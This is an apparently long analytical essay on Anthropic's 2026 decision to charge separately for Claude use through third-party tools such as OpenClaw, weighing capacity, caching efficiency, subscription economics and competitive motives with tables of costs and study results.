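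These direct requests also include a Claude Code version number, because Anthropic uses it to decide which newer models a request may reach. Sending this number appears to conflict with Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which prohibits providing access to Claude through services that use consumer subscriptions or "misrepresent the product or client being used". Anthropic published the current version on 8 October, the day after it introduced the credits, and the policy took effect on 12 November, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The clause concerns giving other people access, so it may not apply to someone who runs OpenClaw only for themselves. However, the exception on the legal page covers only the real Claude Code program, so it offers such a user little protection.

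For a subscriber choosing how to connect a tool in late 2026, the position was roughly this:

| Way of using Claude | What pays |
| --- | --- |
| Claude's own apps and Claude Code | Plan limits |
| The subscriber's own scripts with the Agent SDK or `claude -p`, under a plan login | Plan limits |
| OpenClaw, Claude Code route | Plan limits, as OpenClaw's developers understand the rule |
| OpenClaw or another harness, direct route | Extra usage, going by the July report |
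| Any third-party tool with an API key | On Max, Ultra and Team, the monthly API credit and then the user; on Pro, the user from the start |

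## The arguments for and against the decision

Most of the argument over the April decision took place within a few days on X, Hacker News and developers' blogs. Anthropic and its defenders said that scarce computing capacity should go first to people using its own products. Critics replied that subscribers had paid for an allowance and should be able to use it through any program they liked. Others blamed the flat price and thought anyone who runs Claude automatically should pay by the token.

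### Anthropic's case

Boris Cherny gave Anthropic's reasons in the post of 3 April and in replies to users over the following days. Together with the email to subscribers, and with a few gaps filled in by people who defended the decision, they amount to this argument:

1. Anthropic does not have enough computing capacity to meet all the demand for Claude.
2. It set the prices and limits of its plans for people who use Claude in bursts, with long gaps in between.
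3. Agents in third-party tools run for much longer, and Anthropic finds their requests harder to serve efficiently.
4. If the plans cover these agents, other customers will get worse service, lower limits or higher prices.
5. Anthropic should therefore put customers of its own products and its API first, and charge for third-party tools by the token.

The first premise has good support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen roughly 80-fold growth in revenue and usage, as Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Axios noted that Anthropic had tightened session limits at busy times for subscribers in general before the April decision.

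Cherny said little about the second premise beyond "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), Anthropic designed the plans for conversation, in which a person types a question and reads the answer. That description is too narrow, because the plans also include Claude Code, which can make dozens of tool calls on one instruction. The blogger jasonp gave a better explanation in *What's Anthropic up to?*, writing that the price assumed "you weren't going to stay awake 24 hours per day".

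A commenter under firloop's post guessed that a typical subscriber uses about 15% of what the limits allow, and that an OpenClaw user can use six to eight times as much as a person. The commenter gave no source, and eight times 15% would exceed the limits, but the guess helps illustrate the argument. Suppose ten people pay for Max 5x and each uses 15% of the weekly allowance. Anthropic collects $1,000 a month and serves one and a half full allowances. If two of them then connect agents that use their full allowances without exceeding any limit, Anthropic still collects $1,000 but has to serve 3.2 full allowances, more than twice as much as before.

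Cherny supported the third premise mainly by pointing to prompt caching. He said Anthropic had built its own tools to make the most of it, and that third-party services were not optimised in the same way. When users accused Anthropic of turning against open source, he answered that the decision was "more about engineering constraints", as InfoWorld reported, and that Anthropic's systems were "highly optimized for one kind of workload".

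Cherny had also tried to make OpenClaw cheaper to run. He told users that he had submitted several pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, to help OpenClaw reuse more stored text. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for version 2026.4.5 support this: they list six caching changes and thank Cherny and one other contributor. *Prompt Caching as a First-Class Constraint in Harness Engineering* (2026), which attributes the first of these changes to a core author of Claude Code, explains three of them:

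- When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw now deletes the newest tool results first. This seems backwards, because the newest results are usually the most relevant. But a cut near the start would make most of the stored text useless. If Claude needs a deleted result again, OpenClaw can reread the file.
- OpenClaw lists its tools in the same order every time. The list comes near the top of each request, so even a change of order would do the same damage.
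- OpenClaw waits longer before removing old images from a conversation, for the same reason.

Cherny said the changes should help people who were now paying for OpenClaw through extra usage or the API. The changes make it harder to argue that Anthropic simply wanted OpenClaw gone. They also slightly weaken the third premise, because they show that developers could fix some of the inefficiency.

Users could also reduce some of this usage themselves. Jared Tate, a developer who had said he would cancel his subscriptions, accepted Cherny's engineering explanation and described how he had cut his own usage. He set OpenClaw to keep stored text for an hour and to send a heartbeat every 55 minutes, just before the text expired.

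A critic could reasonably ask why Anthropic didn't keep covering any tool that met an efficiency standard. The best answer is probably that even an efficient agent can use far more computing power than a person, because it can work all night.

Some of Anthropic's defenders thought it could justify such restrictions without citing limited capacity. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients*, a blog post about the January block on OpenCode, says that tokens on the $200 plan cost roughly a fifth of the API price. The post argues that a company can sensibly lose money on such a discount to build up its own products, especially as Claude Code also gives Anthropic useful data on which suggestions people accept or reject. But it says no company should have to lose money "to grow a competitor".

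The blogger discloses in the post that their own company makes a coding tool. On the post's argument, Anthropic could refuse to cover outside tools even if half its servers were idle, so the argument doesn't depend on what those tools cost. But accepting it means accepting that competition was a reason for the decision, which Cherny denied. The argument also fits OpenClaw less well than OpenCode, whose developers were selling their own $200 plan. OpenClaw is free and belongs to a foundation, although its creator works for OpenAI.

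### The case for choosing one's own tool

Many critics began with the fact that Claude plans already had limits. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A subscriber pays a fixed price for a capped allowance.
2. The caps limit how much work a subscriber can give Anthropic's servers, whichever program sends the requests.
3. Someone who stays within the caps is therefore using only what they paid for.
4. So subscribers should choose the program themselves, and if the caps are too generous, Anthropic should lower them for everyone.

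The Hacker News commenter goosejuice, who did not use OpenClaw, argued this most directly under firloop's post: "The agent consuming those tokens is irrelevant." Goosejuice believed that Anthropic was using OpenClaw as a cover story and really wanted to subsidise its own tools to keep people on its platform.

The weekly cap is a good answer to the concern about agents that run around the clock. One subscriber in the same discussion reported that filling a single five-hour window used about 10% of the weekly allowance, which would allow about ten of the 33 or so windows in a week. Another put the figure at 20%, which would allow five. The share probably varies by plan, but at either rate the cap already prevented subscribers from running Claude at full speed day and night.

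Anthropic's defenders replied that the company could afford to set the caps so high only because most people would stay well below them. One compared OpenClaw users to diners who fill a box with sushi at the end of an all-you-can-eat meal because they have "paid for it". A fairer comparison would be a restaurant that sells a ten-plate dinner and objects when somebody eats all ten plates. Still, the critics tend to overlook that lowering the caps for everyone would also hurt the programmer who works normally for most of the month and then has one very busy week.

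One objection to the second premise is that if a third-party tool reuses less stored text than Claude Code does, the same conversation could take more computing. The choice of program would then matter, unless Anthropic's usage limits already account for the difference.

Critics also had practical reasons for wanting to use other programs. *Anthropic is pushing away its paying customers* (2026), a post on rogs.me by a subscriber who paid $100 a month, describes losing more than OpenClaw. He had also been using his plan through CLIProxyAPI, a program that connected Claude to add-ons for the text editor Emacs, including one that drafts descriptions of code changes. He had published his settings and helped other people copy them only two months earlier. In the Hacker News discussion that followed Peter Steinberger's comment, a developer with 25 years' experience at Microsoft and Apple reported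 much better results with their own harness than with Anthropic's. At $200 a month, this developer wrote, "I should be able to use it in a way that works for me."

The April policy covered both drafting an occasional note in Emacs and running an agent all night, because both used an outside program. Cherny's argument about usage patterns justifies charging extra for the agent, but it is a much weaker reason to charge extra for the note.

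The investor Garry Tan, in *Anthropic's War on Its Own Power Users* (2026), saw Anthropic's blocks on outside tools in January and February as a way of locking customers in, and his reasoning applies equally to the April decision. Claude Code is closed source, and subscribers can't use a Max plan with a competing tool. If they could, they could easily keep the tool and switch models whenever a rival released a better one. Tan quoted a Hacker News comment that Anthropic would then be "one benchmark away from losing half their users". On this view, Anthropic restricts outside tools because they make Claude easy to replace, and it would have that reason however efficiently the tools ran.

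### Copied features and short notice

Steinberger took the timing as a sign of Anthropic's motive, writing on X that the company had first copied popular features into its "closed harness" and then moved to "lock out open source". Anthropic had recently given Claude Code some of the features that had made OpenClaw popular, such as letting people message an agent through Telegram or Discord. It then made OpenClaw more expensive to use with Claude, while subscriptions still covered Claude Code.

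Copying alone is a weak complaint, because OpenClaw's licence lets anyone reuse and modify it. The complaint is stronger when it covers both the copying and the end of subscription coverage. *Anthropic Just Closed the Subscription Loophole* (2026), a developer's blog post, argues that if Claude Code were really the better tool for running agents, users would move to it without being pushed. After 4 April, it was harder to tell which tool users preferred, because their plan covered the model in Claude Code but the same model cost extra in OpenClaw. A subscriber posting as @ashen_one, who ran two OpenClaw assistants on a $200 plan, made a similar point about Claude Cowork, which they saw as a direct rival to OpenClaw.

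The order of events does not prove the charge, though. A company that was short of capacity and saw people using agents heavily would also have a reason to build a more efficient agent of its own and then stop subsidising the others, and outsiders would see the same sequence.

Steinberger's job at OpenAI gave him an interest in the dispute. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that he called the decision "sad for the ecosystem" but credited Cherny with reducing its impact. When someone argued that outside tools didn't belong on flat-rate plans, he answered that OpenClaw already worked with subscriptions from several other AI companies.

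The complaint about notice does not depend on Anthropic's motive. Subscribers had paid in advance and built their assistants around the plan, and Anthropic gave them less than a day to find an alternative. The same blog post calls Anthropic's technical justification "sound" but still describes the change as a bait and switch, because it came in the middle of a billing period, after Anthropic had long done little to enforce its terms.

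Steinberger says he and Dave Morin privately won a week's delay, which strengthens this complaint. Messina's *Boom! OpenAI hires Peter Steinberger, creator of OpenClaw* had named Morin in February as head of the new OpenClaw foundation, so Anthropic was dealing with the two people most responsible for the project. If Steinberger is right, Anthropic had decided on the change at least a week before it told subscribers. The delay gave subscribers seven more days of use on the plan but no extra warning, because nobody told them about it.

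Anthropic offered refunds and a month's credit, which reduced the financial harm. The change was also less of a surprise to people who followed the subject closely, and the analyst at Forrester wrote that it had been "on the radar for a while". But a subscriber who hadn't heard about OpenCode had little reason to expect it. Anthropic could have given a few weeks' notice of the same policy, though it would have had to carry the extra load during that time. Its public reasons explain why it wanted the change, but not why it made the change so quickly.

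The blog post also predicted that the short notice would backfire. According to the post, people were sharing instructions within hours for running OpenClaw through Claude Code instead. It warned that Anthropic could end up with the same server load and angrier customers, and that blocking each new workaround would make relations worse.

### The case for metering all heavy use

Some people thought the April policy drew the line in the wrong place. On their view it matters little whether an agent runs in OpenClaw or in Claude Code:

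1. A person can type and read only so much in a day, while an agent has no such limit.
2. Automated use costs money to serve whether it comes from OpenClaw, a `claude -p` script or Claude Code's own `/loop` command.
3. A flat price far below the cost of heavy use attracts heavy users, and somebody else has to pay for them.
4. Anyone who runs Claude automatically should therefore pay by the token, whatever program they use.

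*Anthropic OpenClaw billing raises AI cost questions* compares Claude plans to gym memberships, which are profitable because most members rarely go. The comparison doesn't quite fit agents, which can keep running long after even the keenest gym member would tire. Axios wrote in May that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. It expected every AI company to move away from unlimited use eventually. The Decoder had similarly concluded in April that flat prices and agents that never stop "don't mix".

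One developer who replied to Steinberger on Hacker News suggested that subscriptions should cover use on a "human scale of comprehension" and API keys should cover everything else. Brian Vasquez, an AI developer quoted by InfoWorld, blamed Anthropic, writing that it had "oversold their server capacity" and was now facing the consequences of a bad bet. If he is right, OpenClaw users were only responding to its pricing.

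Anthropic moved towards this position in May, when it planned to put its own `claude -p` command on the same separate credit as outside tools. Noah Zweben, the product manager for Claude Code, called the change a "huge SDK credit simplification". According to solomonneas.dev's *Anthropic Calls It SDK Credit Simplification*, Anthropic wanted to separate use by people from automated use, and to subsidise only a limited amount of the latter. The post calls the logic coherent but the presentation misleading, because Anthropic described a loss for heavy users as a benefit.

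The May plan also showed how hard it is to define automated use. The new credit would not affect Orca, a programming app that opens Claude Code in ordinary terminal tabs, according to its makers. It did cover T3 Code, a similar app, and Theo Brown, who speaks for that project, called this a downgrade for its users. A programmer could therefore pay differently for the same work depending on how the app started Claude Code. Claude Code's `/loop` command would presumably have stayed under the subscription too, although it repeats a task without anyone typing.

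A commenter under firloop's post suggested a way around this problem. Anthropic could count usage against the limits at a rising rate when heavy use continues around the clock, whether a person or a program sends the requests. Someone who works hard for a day and then sleeps would notice no difference, while an agent running nonstop would soon reach the limit. This would keep the flat price and let people choose their tools. It would not help with an agent that runs only in office hours but makes poor use of cached text, so it addresses Cherny's point about usage patterns better than his point about caching.

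The main argument against metering is that people have good reasons to like flat prices. Tan wrote that people who build personal agents "don't want to count tokens", and that a predictable cost puts them off less than a low one that varies. On a flat plan, they can try an idea that will probably fail without paying extra, while on a metered plan they first have to decide whether each experiment is worth the money. This fits the experience of the Forrester analyst, who relied on the assistant every day but found the cost unacceptable once it had become "a metered resource".

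Flat-rate subscriptions also benefit the seller. 12 Grams of Carbon points out that per-token billing charges the people who love a product most the highest bills and leaves the company unable to predict its monthly income. A subscription solves both problems and brings in customers who might never have opened an API account.

Supporters of metering can reply that a prepaid balance protects people from a surprise bill, because use stops when the balance runs out. But it doesn't remove the small hesitation before each experiment. Large companies also have trouble with metered use. Axios, citing The Information, reported in May that ServiceNow and Uber had already used up their AI token budgets for the whole year.

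Tan proposed a flat plan at $200 a month or more that would work with any program. Tan believed Anthropic could make money on such a plan if it designed the tiers well, but gave no figures. Without them, it is hard to know whether $200 would be enough or whether the price would have to be so high that few people would buy the plan.

### Where the positions part

Three factual questions separate these positions:

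- What do outside tools cost to serve? If OpenClaw uses much more computing than Claude Code for the same work, Anthropic has a reason to treat the two differently. If the difference comes only from how long an agent runs, that favours metering all automated use.
- Was the motive capacity or competition? The developer Manton Reece (2026), in *Peter Steinberger temporarily blocked from Claude*, thought that Anthropic was either becoming less open or favouring profitable users because it was short of computing power, and "maybe both". Steinberger's charge requires competition to have played a real part in the decision.
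- What had Anthropic promised subscribers? The critics treat the allowance as something subscribers had bought and could spend as they wished, while Anthropic's defenders treat it as a ceiling on ordinary use of Anthropic's own products.

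## Do third-party tools cost more to serve?

Anthropic defended the April decision by claiming that people who connect third-party tools use more of their allowance, because the tools keep working after the user stops, and that these tools need more computing than Claude Code to do the same work. Only the second claim would make an OpenClaw assistant more expensive to serve than Claude Code left running all night.

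Heavy OpenClaw users got far more out of their plans than they paid for, but so did heavy users of Claude Code. OpenClaw also seems to have had a caching problem in early 2026. How much more OpenClaw cost to serve than Claude Code for the same work is still unknown.

### What a full allowance is worth

In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis tried to measure how much use the plans allow. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (2026), it bought one of each Anthropic and OpenAI plan and ran long coding tasks until it had used up the weekly limit. It then calculated each plan's API-equivalent value, which is what the same tokens would have cost through the API. Anthropic's own cost of serving those tokens is a separate figure and presumably much lower.

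SemiAnalysis got about $8,000 worth of tokens a month from the $200 Max 20x plan, while many people had believed that a $200 plan topped out at about $2,000. The table combines the values Codesota (2026) lists for each plan with the break-even points in TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026).

| Plan | Monthly price | Maximum API-equivalent value | Average use at which Anthropic breaks even |
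| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro | $20 | $400 | 20% |
| Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 20% |
| Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 10% |

SemiAnalysis couldn't see Anthropic's costs from a subscriber's account, so the last column must depend on an assumption about them. All three percentages fit if serving a token costs a quarter of its API price. A full Max 20x allowance would then cost Anthropic $2,000, ten times the $200 fee.

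By these figures, Max 20x gave 20 times as much use a month as Pro, but in late 2026 Anthropic lists its weekly allowance as only ten times Pro's. Anthropic may have changed the limits after June, or SemiAnalysis may have overestimated Max 20x. If the Pro figure is right and the ratio was already ten in June, Max 20x was worth about $4,000.

### Why usage limits do not settle the question

Usage limits already cap what each subscriber can cost Anthropic, as critics of the decision argued, but Anthropic's profit depends on the average cost per subscriber.

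A few heavy users could push that average too high on the $200 plan. The example below is based on SemiAnalysis's $8,000 figure and the assumption that serving costs a quarter of the API price. The usage levels are invented.

1. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance costs Anthropic $2,000 a month, so Anthropic breaks even at 10% average use.
2. At first, everyone uses 5%. Each subscriber costs $100, which leaves Anthropic $100 of the fee.
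3. A tenth of the subscribers then connect agents and rise to 90%. The rest stay at 5%.
4. Average use is now 13.5%, and the average cost is $270. Anthropic loses $70 a month per subscriber.

Nobody in this example has exceeded a limit. If only six in a hundred subscribers made the change, Anthropic would lose a little money on the plan. So the critics could be right that OpenClaw users stayed within the plan's limits, and Anthropic could still be losing money because of those users.

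The critics proposed lowering the caps for everyone instead. On these assumptions, the cap would have to fall to a tenth of its existing level, or $800 worth of tokens a month, to be safe even if every subscriber used all of it.

But the result depends heavily on the serving cost, which Anthropic hasn't published. Codesota worked backward from the assumption that Anthropic breaks even on a subscriber who uses their full allowance. Serving $8,000 worth of tokens would then cost $200, or 2.5% of the API price. The table repeats the example with that percentage and some others.

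| Serving cost as a share of API price | Break-even use | Cost per subscriber at 5% use | Cost after a tenth rise to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 100% | $10 | $27 |
| 10% | 25% | $40 | $108 |
| 25% | 10% | $100 | $270 |
| 50% | 5% | $200 | $540 |

The agents reduce Anthropic's profit without turning it into a loss if the serving cost is 10% or less. The same is true at 25% if the plan was worth $4,000, because the average cost rises only to $135. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis expects the cost of serving existing models to fall, and thinks a $20 plan with a model at the level of Opus 4.8 could soon be profitable.

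The commenter guessed in April that a typical subscriber uses 15% of the limits. By SemiAnalysis's break-even points, Anthropic would then make money on Pro and Max 5x but lose money on Max 20x, even before anyone connected an agent.

The average cost would rise by the same amount if a tenth of subscribers started using Claude Code at 90% of the limit, so none of this is specific to third-party tools.

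### Subscriptions as a share of Anthropic's computing

In October, another SemiAnalysis article, *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026), estimated that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of its inference compute, the computing that runs models for customers. If both figures are right, Anthropic earns about six times as much from its other customers for the same amount of computing.

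SemiAnalysis calls these numbers rough. It sells the financial model they come from and uses the article to advertise a new dashboard that tracks subscription limits, so it gains if readers think those limits are important. That isn't a reason to dismiss the estimate, but outsiders can't check it without Anthropic's accounts.

The estimate covers all subscribers, including those who only chat or use Claude Code. By October, as far as the billing reports show, Anthropic had been charging direct-route use of OpenClaw to extra usage for six months. If subscribers could still use that much computing, third-party tools on the direct route were not the main reason for it.

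The October test is more useful for judging efficiency. Megalaa and colleagues distinguished four kinds of tokens: new input, input that Anthropic stores for reuse, stored input that the model reads again, and output. They repeatedly sent requests made almost entirely of one kind and watched how far the plan's usage meter moved. Each combination of model and token type used a different amount of the allowance.

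The limits seem to account for poor use of caching, at least in part, since the meter treats stored and new text differently. A tool that makes the model process the same text again would probably reach its limit sooner. This correction may not be exact, because Megalaa and colleagues found that the meter's rates can differ greatly from API prices, so a plan's value depends on the model and the type of work.

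It is also unclear how well this evidence describes April, because AI companies can change their limits without announcing it. In June, SemiAnalysis valued OpenAI's $200 plan at up to $14,000, well above Anthropic's. By October, it was reporting in a headline that Anthropic's subscriptions offered more than five times the value of OpenAI's.

### How much work agents do

Agents use far more tokens than chat conversations do. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each, using the open-source harness OpenHands. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code with several exchanges. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching.

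Token use also varied a lot between attempts at the same task. The most expensive of the four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. In the expensive runs, the agents tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly, and they were not noticeably more successful than in mid-priced runs.

These results support Anthropic's point that a price set for chat doesn't suit agents. But Bai and colleagues used only one harness, so they can't show that some harnesses are worse than others. Claude Code is also a coding agent and works in much the same way.

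A few users have published their own figures:

| User and tool | Reported amount | Approximate amount per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forrester analyst, OpenClaw | $25 to $50 a day after the April change | $25 to $50 |
| Hugging Face blogger, OpenClaw | Over $400 in a week on Claude | $57 |
| Simon Willison, Claude Code | $1,199.79 in 30 days | $40 |

The OpenClaw figures come from the analyst at Forrester and from Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*. The Claude Code figure comes from the programmer Simon Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. He used a program that estimates what a subscriber's tokens would have cost through the API.

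Willison was paying $100 a month and called his use "moderately heavy". By SemiAnalysis's figures, he used about 60% of the Max 5x allowance, three times the break-even point. Someone using Anthropic's own tool can therefore cost Anthropic as much as a heavy OpenClaw user.

Three people are too few to generalize from, and people are more likely to write about their usage when it is high. It's quite possible that OpenClaw users as a group came much closer to their limits than Claude Code users did, which would support Anthropic's claim about volume. Confirming that difference would take data on ordinary users of both tools.

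### The estimate of $1,000 to $5,000 a day

The Next Web reported a much larger number in April, without naming a source. It said one OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens at API prices.

A subscription could hardly have covered usage of $1,000 to $5,000 a day. SemiAnalysis's figure of $8,000 a month for the most expensive plan works out to less than $1,900 a week. An agent using $1,000 a day would exhaust that weekly allowance in under two days, and one using $5,000 a day would exhaust it in about nine hours, though the separate five-hour limit would probably stop it first. This assumes that April's limits were similar to June's, but they would have had to be nearly four times as high to allow even $1,000 a day.

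The Next Web also put the cost of a single task at $0.50 to $2. At those prices, an agent would need to complete 500 to 2,000 tasks a day to reach $1,000. The article may have overstated token prices too. It listed Opus 4.6 input at $15 per million tokens, but on Anthropic's price list only the older Opus 4 and 4.1 cost that much.

Other high figures are well below $1,000. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* reported in February that the German magazine c't spent over $100 in a day testing OpenClaw. The article also mentions users whose agents spent $8 every half hour reading posts on Moltbook, or about $380 a day.

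Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (2026) put Peter Steinberger's OpenAI bill at $1,305,088.81 over 30 days for about 100 agents. The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and worked on OpenClaw's code. That is roughly $435 per agent per day, which OpenAI paid. An API customer without a spending limit could perhaps reach $1,000 a day, but the figure is weak evidence of what Claude subscribers cost Anthropic.

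The Next Web's estimate of more than 135,000 running OpenClaw instances (installed copies of the program) also has no named source, and many of those instances would have used other models or an API key. A later Next Web article, *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, reported 3.2 million OpenClaw users. Neither number is a count of people who connected OpenClaw to a Claude plan, so multiplying either by a daily cost does not give Anthropic's losses.

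### What caching saves

The claim about efficiency depends mostly on prompt caching, because an agent resends so much of the same text. Anthropic's *Pricing* shows how much caching saves an API customer in late 2026, with prices given relative to the normal price of an input token.

| Type of input | Relative price |
| --- | --- |
| New text, not stored | 1 |
| New text, stored for five minutes | 1.25 |
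| New text, stored for an hour | 2 |
| Stored text, most models | 0.1 |
| Stored text, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0.05 |
| Stored text, Fable 5.2 | 0.025 |

Storing text for five minutes pays for itself after one reuse, and storing it for an hour pays for itself after two. Each reuse restarts the storage period, so text can stay available all day if requests come often enough.

According to Anthropic, stored text cost a tenth of the normal price in October 2025, before some 2026 models brought lower rates. New text therefore probably cost about ten times as much as stored text around the time of the decision. On Fable 5.2, new text costs 40 times as much. The size of the discount suggests that caching saves Anthropic a great deal of computing, although these figures are prices, not Anthropic's own costs.

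### One assistant with and without caching

Suppose an OpenClaw assistant only runs background checks, 48 a day, and each sends 50,000 input tokens. In 30 days it sends 72 million tokens. At Sonnet 4.5's price of $3 per million input tokens, they cost $216 without caching, or $21.60 if all of them are read from the cache.

The difference depends on timing. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt caching*, OpenClaw caches text for five minutes by default when it calls Anthropic directly. If an assistant woke every half hour, the cache would expire between calls, and everything would have to be stored again at the higher price. The assistant would cost $270 a month, more than it would without caching.

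The normal setting for a subscriber is also lower than 48 checks a day. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* still listed a default of one check an hour for plan logins in October. The table shows what the same assistant would cost under different settings.

| Interval between checks | Caching | Cost in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | None | $216 |
| 30 minutes | Five minutes, always expired | $270 |
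| 30 minutes | One hour, always available | $21.60 |
| 60 minutes | None | $108 |
| 60 minutes | One hour, always just expired | $216 |
| 55 minutes | One hour, always available | About $12 |

The calculation leaves out Claude's answers, the first request that stores the text, and anything the user asks for. It also assumes one request per check. If the assistant has to open an inbox, it sends more requests within seconds, and these can reuse the text the first one stored.

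The last two rows show how much a small change can matter. The one-hour cache period starts when a request begins, so a check exactly one hour later arrives slightly too late. OpenClaw therefore suggests running recurring checks every 55 minutes with this cache, the interval Jared Tate chose in April.

The February case in Notebookcheck looks like an example of expensive third-party use. A user's assistant sent about 120,000 tokens to an Opus model every 30 minutes, at roughly $0.75 each time, and spent $18.75 overnight, mainly to check whether it was daytime. Several Opus models cost $5 per million input tokens, and at that rate storing 120,000 tokens for five minutes costs exactly $0.75. The user was probably paying every half hour to store the whole conversation in a copy that expired before the next request.

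### Caching on a subscription before April

The best evidence on caching for subscribers comes from OpenClaw's documentation. In February 2026, its page *Anthropic (Claude)* described OpenClaw's support for prompt caching as "API-only; subscription auth does not honor cache settings". OpenClaw kept this wording in version 2026.3.22, shortly before Anthropic's decision.

If the direct route had no caching, the hourly assistant in the example used $108 worth of tokens a month, compared with about $12 for a well-timed one. On a Pro plan, $108 would be 27% of the maximum SemiAnalysis found, which is above the 20% break-even point even before the subscriber asks Claude anything. On Max 5x it would be about 5%, and on Max 20x just over 1%. These shares are rough because the usage meter doesn't follow API prices exactly.

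The sentence in the documentation could also mean only that Anthropic's servers ignored OpenClaw's choice of cache lifetime but still stored some text under their own rules. It also doesn't make clear whether the limitation came from OpenClaw's code or from Anthropic's servers. If it came from Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could have fixed part of the waste that Cherny complained about itself.

Claude Code makes better use of the cache on a subscription. It puts instructions that rarely change at the start of each request and adds new material at the end. Anthropic says that Claude Code uses a one-hour cache for the main conversation as long as the plan covers the usage. This includes `claude -p` and the Agent SDK, so OpenClaw should also get the one-hour cache when it runs through Claude Code. When the subscriber pays through extra usage or an API key, the cache lasts five minutes unless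 they change the setting.

Claude Code can also lose its stored text. Switching models makes Claude process the whole conversation again, and on most models, so does changing the amount of reasoning. When Claude Code starts helper agents for side tasks, their stored text lasts only five minutes by default, even on a subscription.

OpenClaw has since fixed many of its own inefficiencies, beginning with the changes Cherny contributed to in April. By November it kept its list of tools the same whether a request came from a user, a scheduled task or a restart. It also shortened long tool results once, before first sending them, so that the text would be the same in later requests. The efficiency argument was probably stronger in early April than in late 2026.

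### What comparisons of harnesses found

Two studies give some idea of how much the choice of harness can matter. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer at the Taiwanese company Pegatron for two 28-day periods. In the first, the developer used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 through the API. 99.3% of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the cost per million tokens by 88.6%, from about $5 to $0.57.

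In the other period, the developer used OpenCode, the tool Anthropic had blocked in January, with a Chinese model on the company's own hardware. The cache supplied 86.4% of the input, so 13.6% needed processing again, compared with 0.7% for the first setup. If both rates applied to the same Claude model, with cached input at 0.1 times the normal price and the rest at 1.25 times, OpenCode's input would cost about 2.4 times as much per token.

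That calculation only shows how much a gap of this size would matter. Peng and colleagues changed the model and the server along with the harness, so OpenCode may not be the cause of the lower figure. The developer was also working steadily on code, which keeps cached text in use. Caching is much harder for an assistant that runs once an hour.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, kept the model the same and changed only the harness. They gave seven harnesses the same 350 software problems, with the same instructions and time limit, and ran each combination three times. These are the average results with GLM 5.1, a Chinese model:

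| Harness | Problems solved | Total cost | Input read from cache | Cost per solved problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenericAgent | 220 | $86 | 66.8% | $0.39 |
| Meta-Harness | 230 | $190 | 72.2% | $0.83 |
| OpenClaw | 249 | $338 | 92.0% | $1.36 |
| Hermes Agent | 256 | $389 | 94.1% | $1.52 |
| ZeroClaw | 244 | $391 | 90.9% | $1.60 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 242 | $513 | 93.7% | $2.12 |
| nanobot | 240 | $525 | 87.7% | $2.18 |

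The most expensive harness cost six times as much as the cheapest, so the program around a model can greatly affect cost. OpenClaw solved the second-most problems, and only two harnesses were cheaper. One of those, Meta-Harness, had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it on the same problems.

GenericAgent, the cheapest harness, used the cache least, but it also sent far less text. Going by the published cache rates, it sent roughly 100 million input tokens in total, compared with about 860 million for OpenClaw. A high cache rate alone therefore doesn't show that a tool is cheap to serve. Anthropic's argument about caching would be incomplete even if Claude Code had the highest rate, because Claude Code might also send more text.

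Zheng and colleagues did not include Claude Code, and they used another company's model and prices for this comparison. The tasks were programming problems with a clear end, rather than ongoing work such as checking an inbox for weeks. They did find that OpenClaw, at least in the version they tested, isn't unusually wasteful among harnesses of its kind.

### The data Anthropic has not published

Only Anthropic can settle most of this. It knows what its computing costs, how close subscribers come to their limits, and how much of each request its servers read from the cache. Its separate charges for the use of third-party tools, which began in April, show that it can also recognise many of them.

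Three comparisons would help most:

- **Use of the allowance:** how much of it subscribers used with OpenClaw before April, compared with subscribers on the same plan who used only Claude Code. Averages alone could hide a small group of very heavy users, so the spread matters too.
- **Cost of the same work:** what it costs Anthropic when OpenClaw and Claude Code do the same tasks on the same Claude model. This should include background checks, because that is where caching is most likely to fail.
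- **Share of the total load:** how much of the computing for subscriptions went to outside tools in March. Even a very wasteful tool would have done little to the service if few subscribers used it.

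## Was the motive capacity or competition?

Anthropic was short of computing power in the spring of 2026, which gave it a reason to cut back. The shortage explains less well why outside tools lost their coverage at all hours while Anthropic's own agents kept theirs, or why Anthropic apparently kept charging for the direct route after new servers arrived. A mix of capacity and competitive motives fits the record better than either alone, though nothing public shows how much each one counted.

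### What to expect from each motive

"Capacity" can mean two things in this dispute. Anthropic may have had too few servers to meet demand, as Boris Cherny suggested, or it may have had enough but not wanted to use them for customers who paid so little. New servers would solve only the first problem. Critics say Anthropic instead wanted to move people from OpenClaw to its own products.

| | Too few servers | Cost of the subsidy | Protecting Anthropic's own products |
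| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which use Anthropic restricts | Use at busy hours | Heavy use in any program | Use in outside programs |
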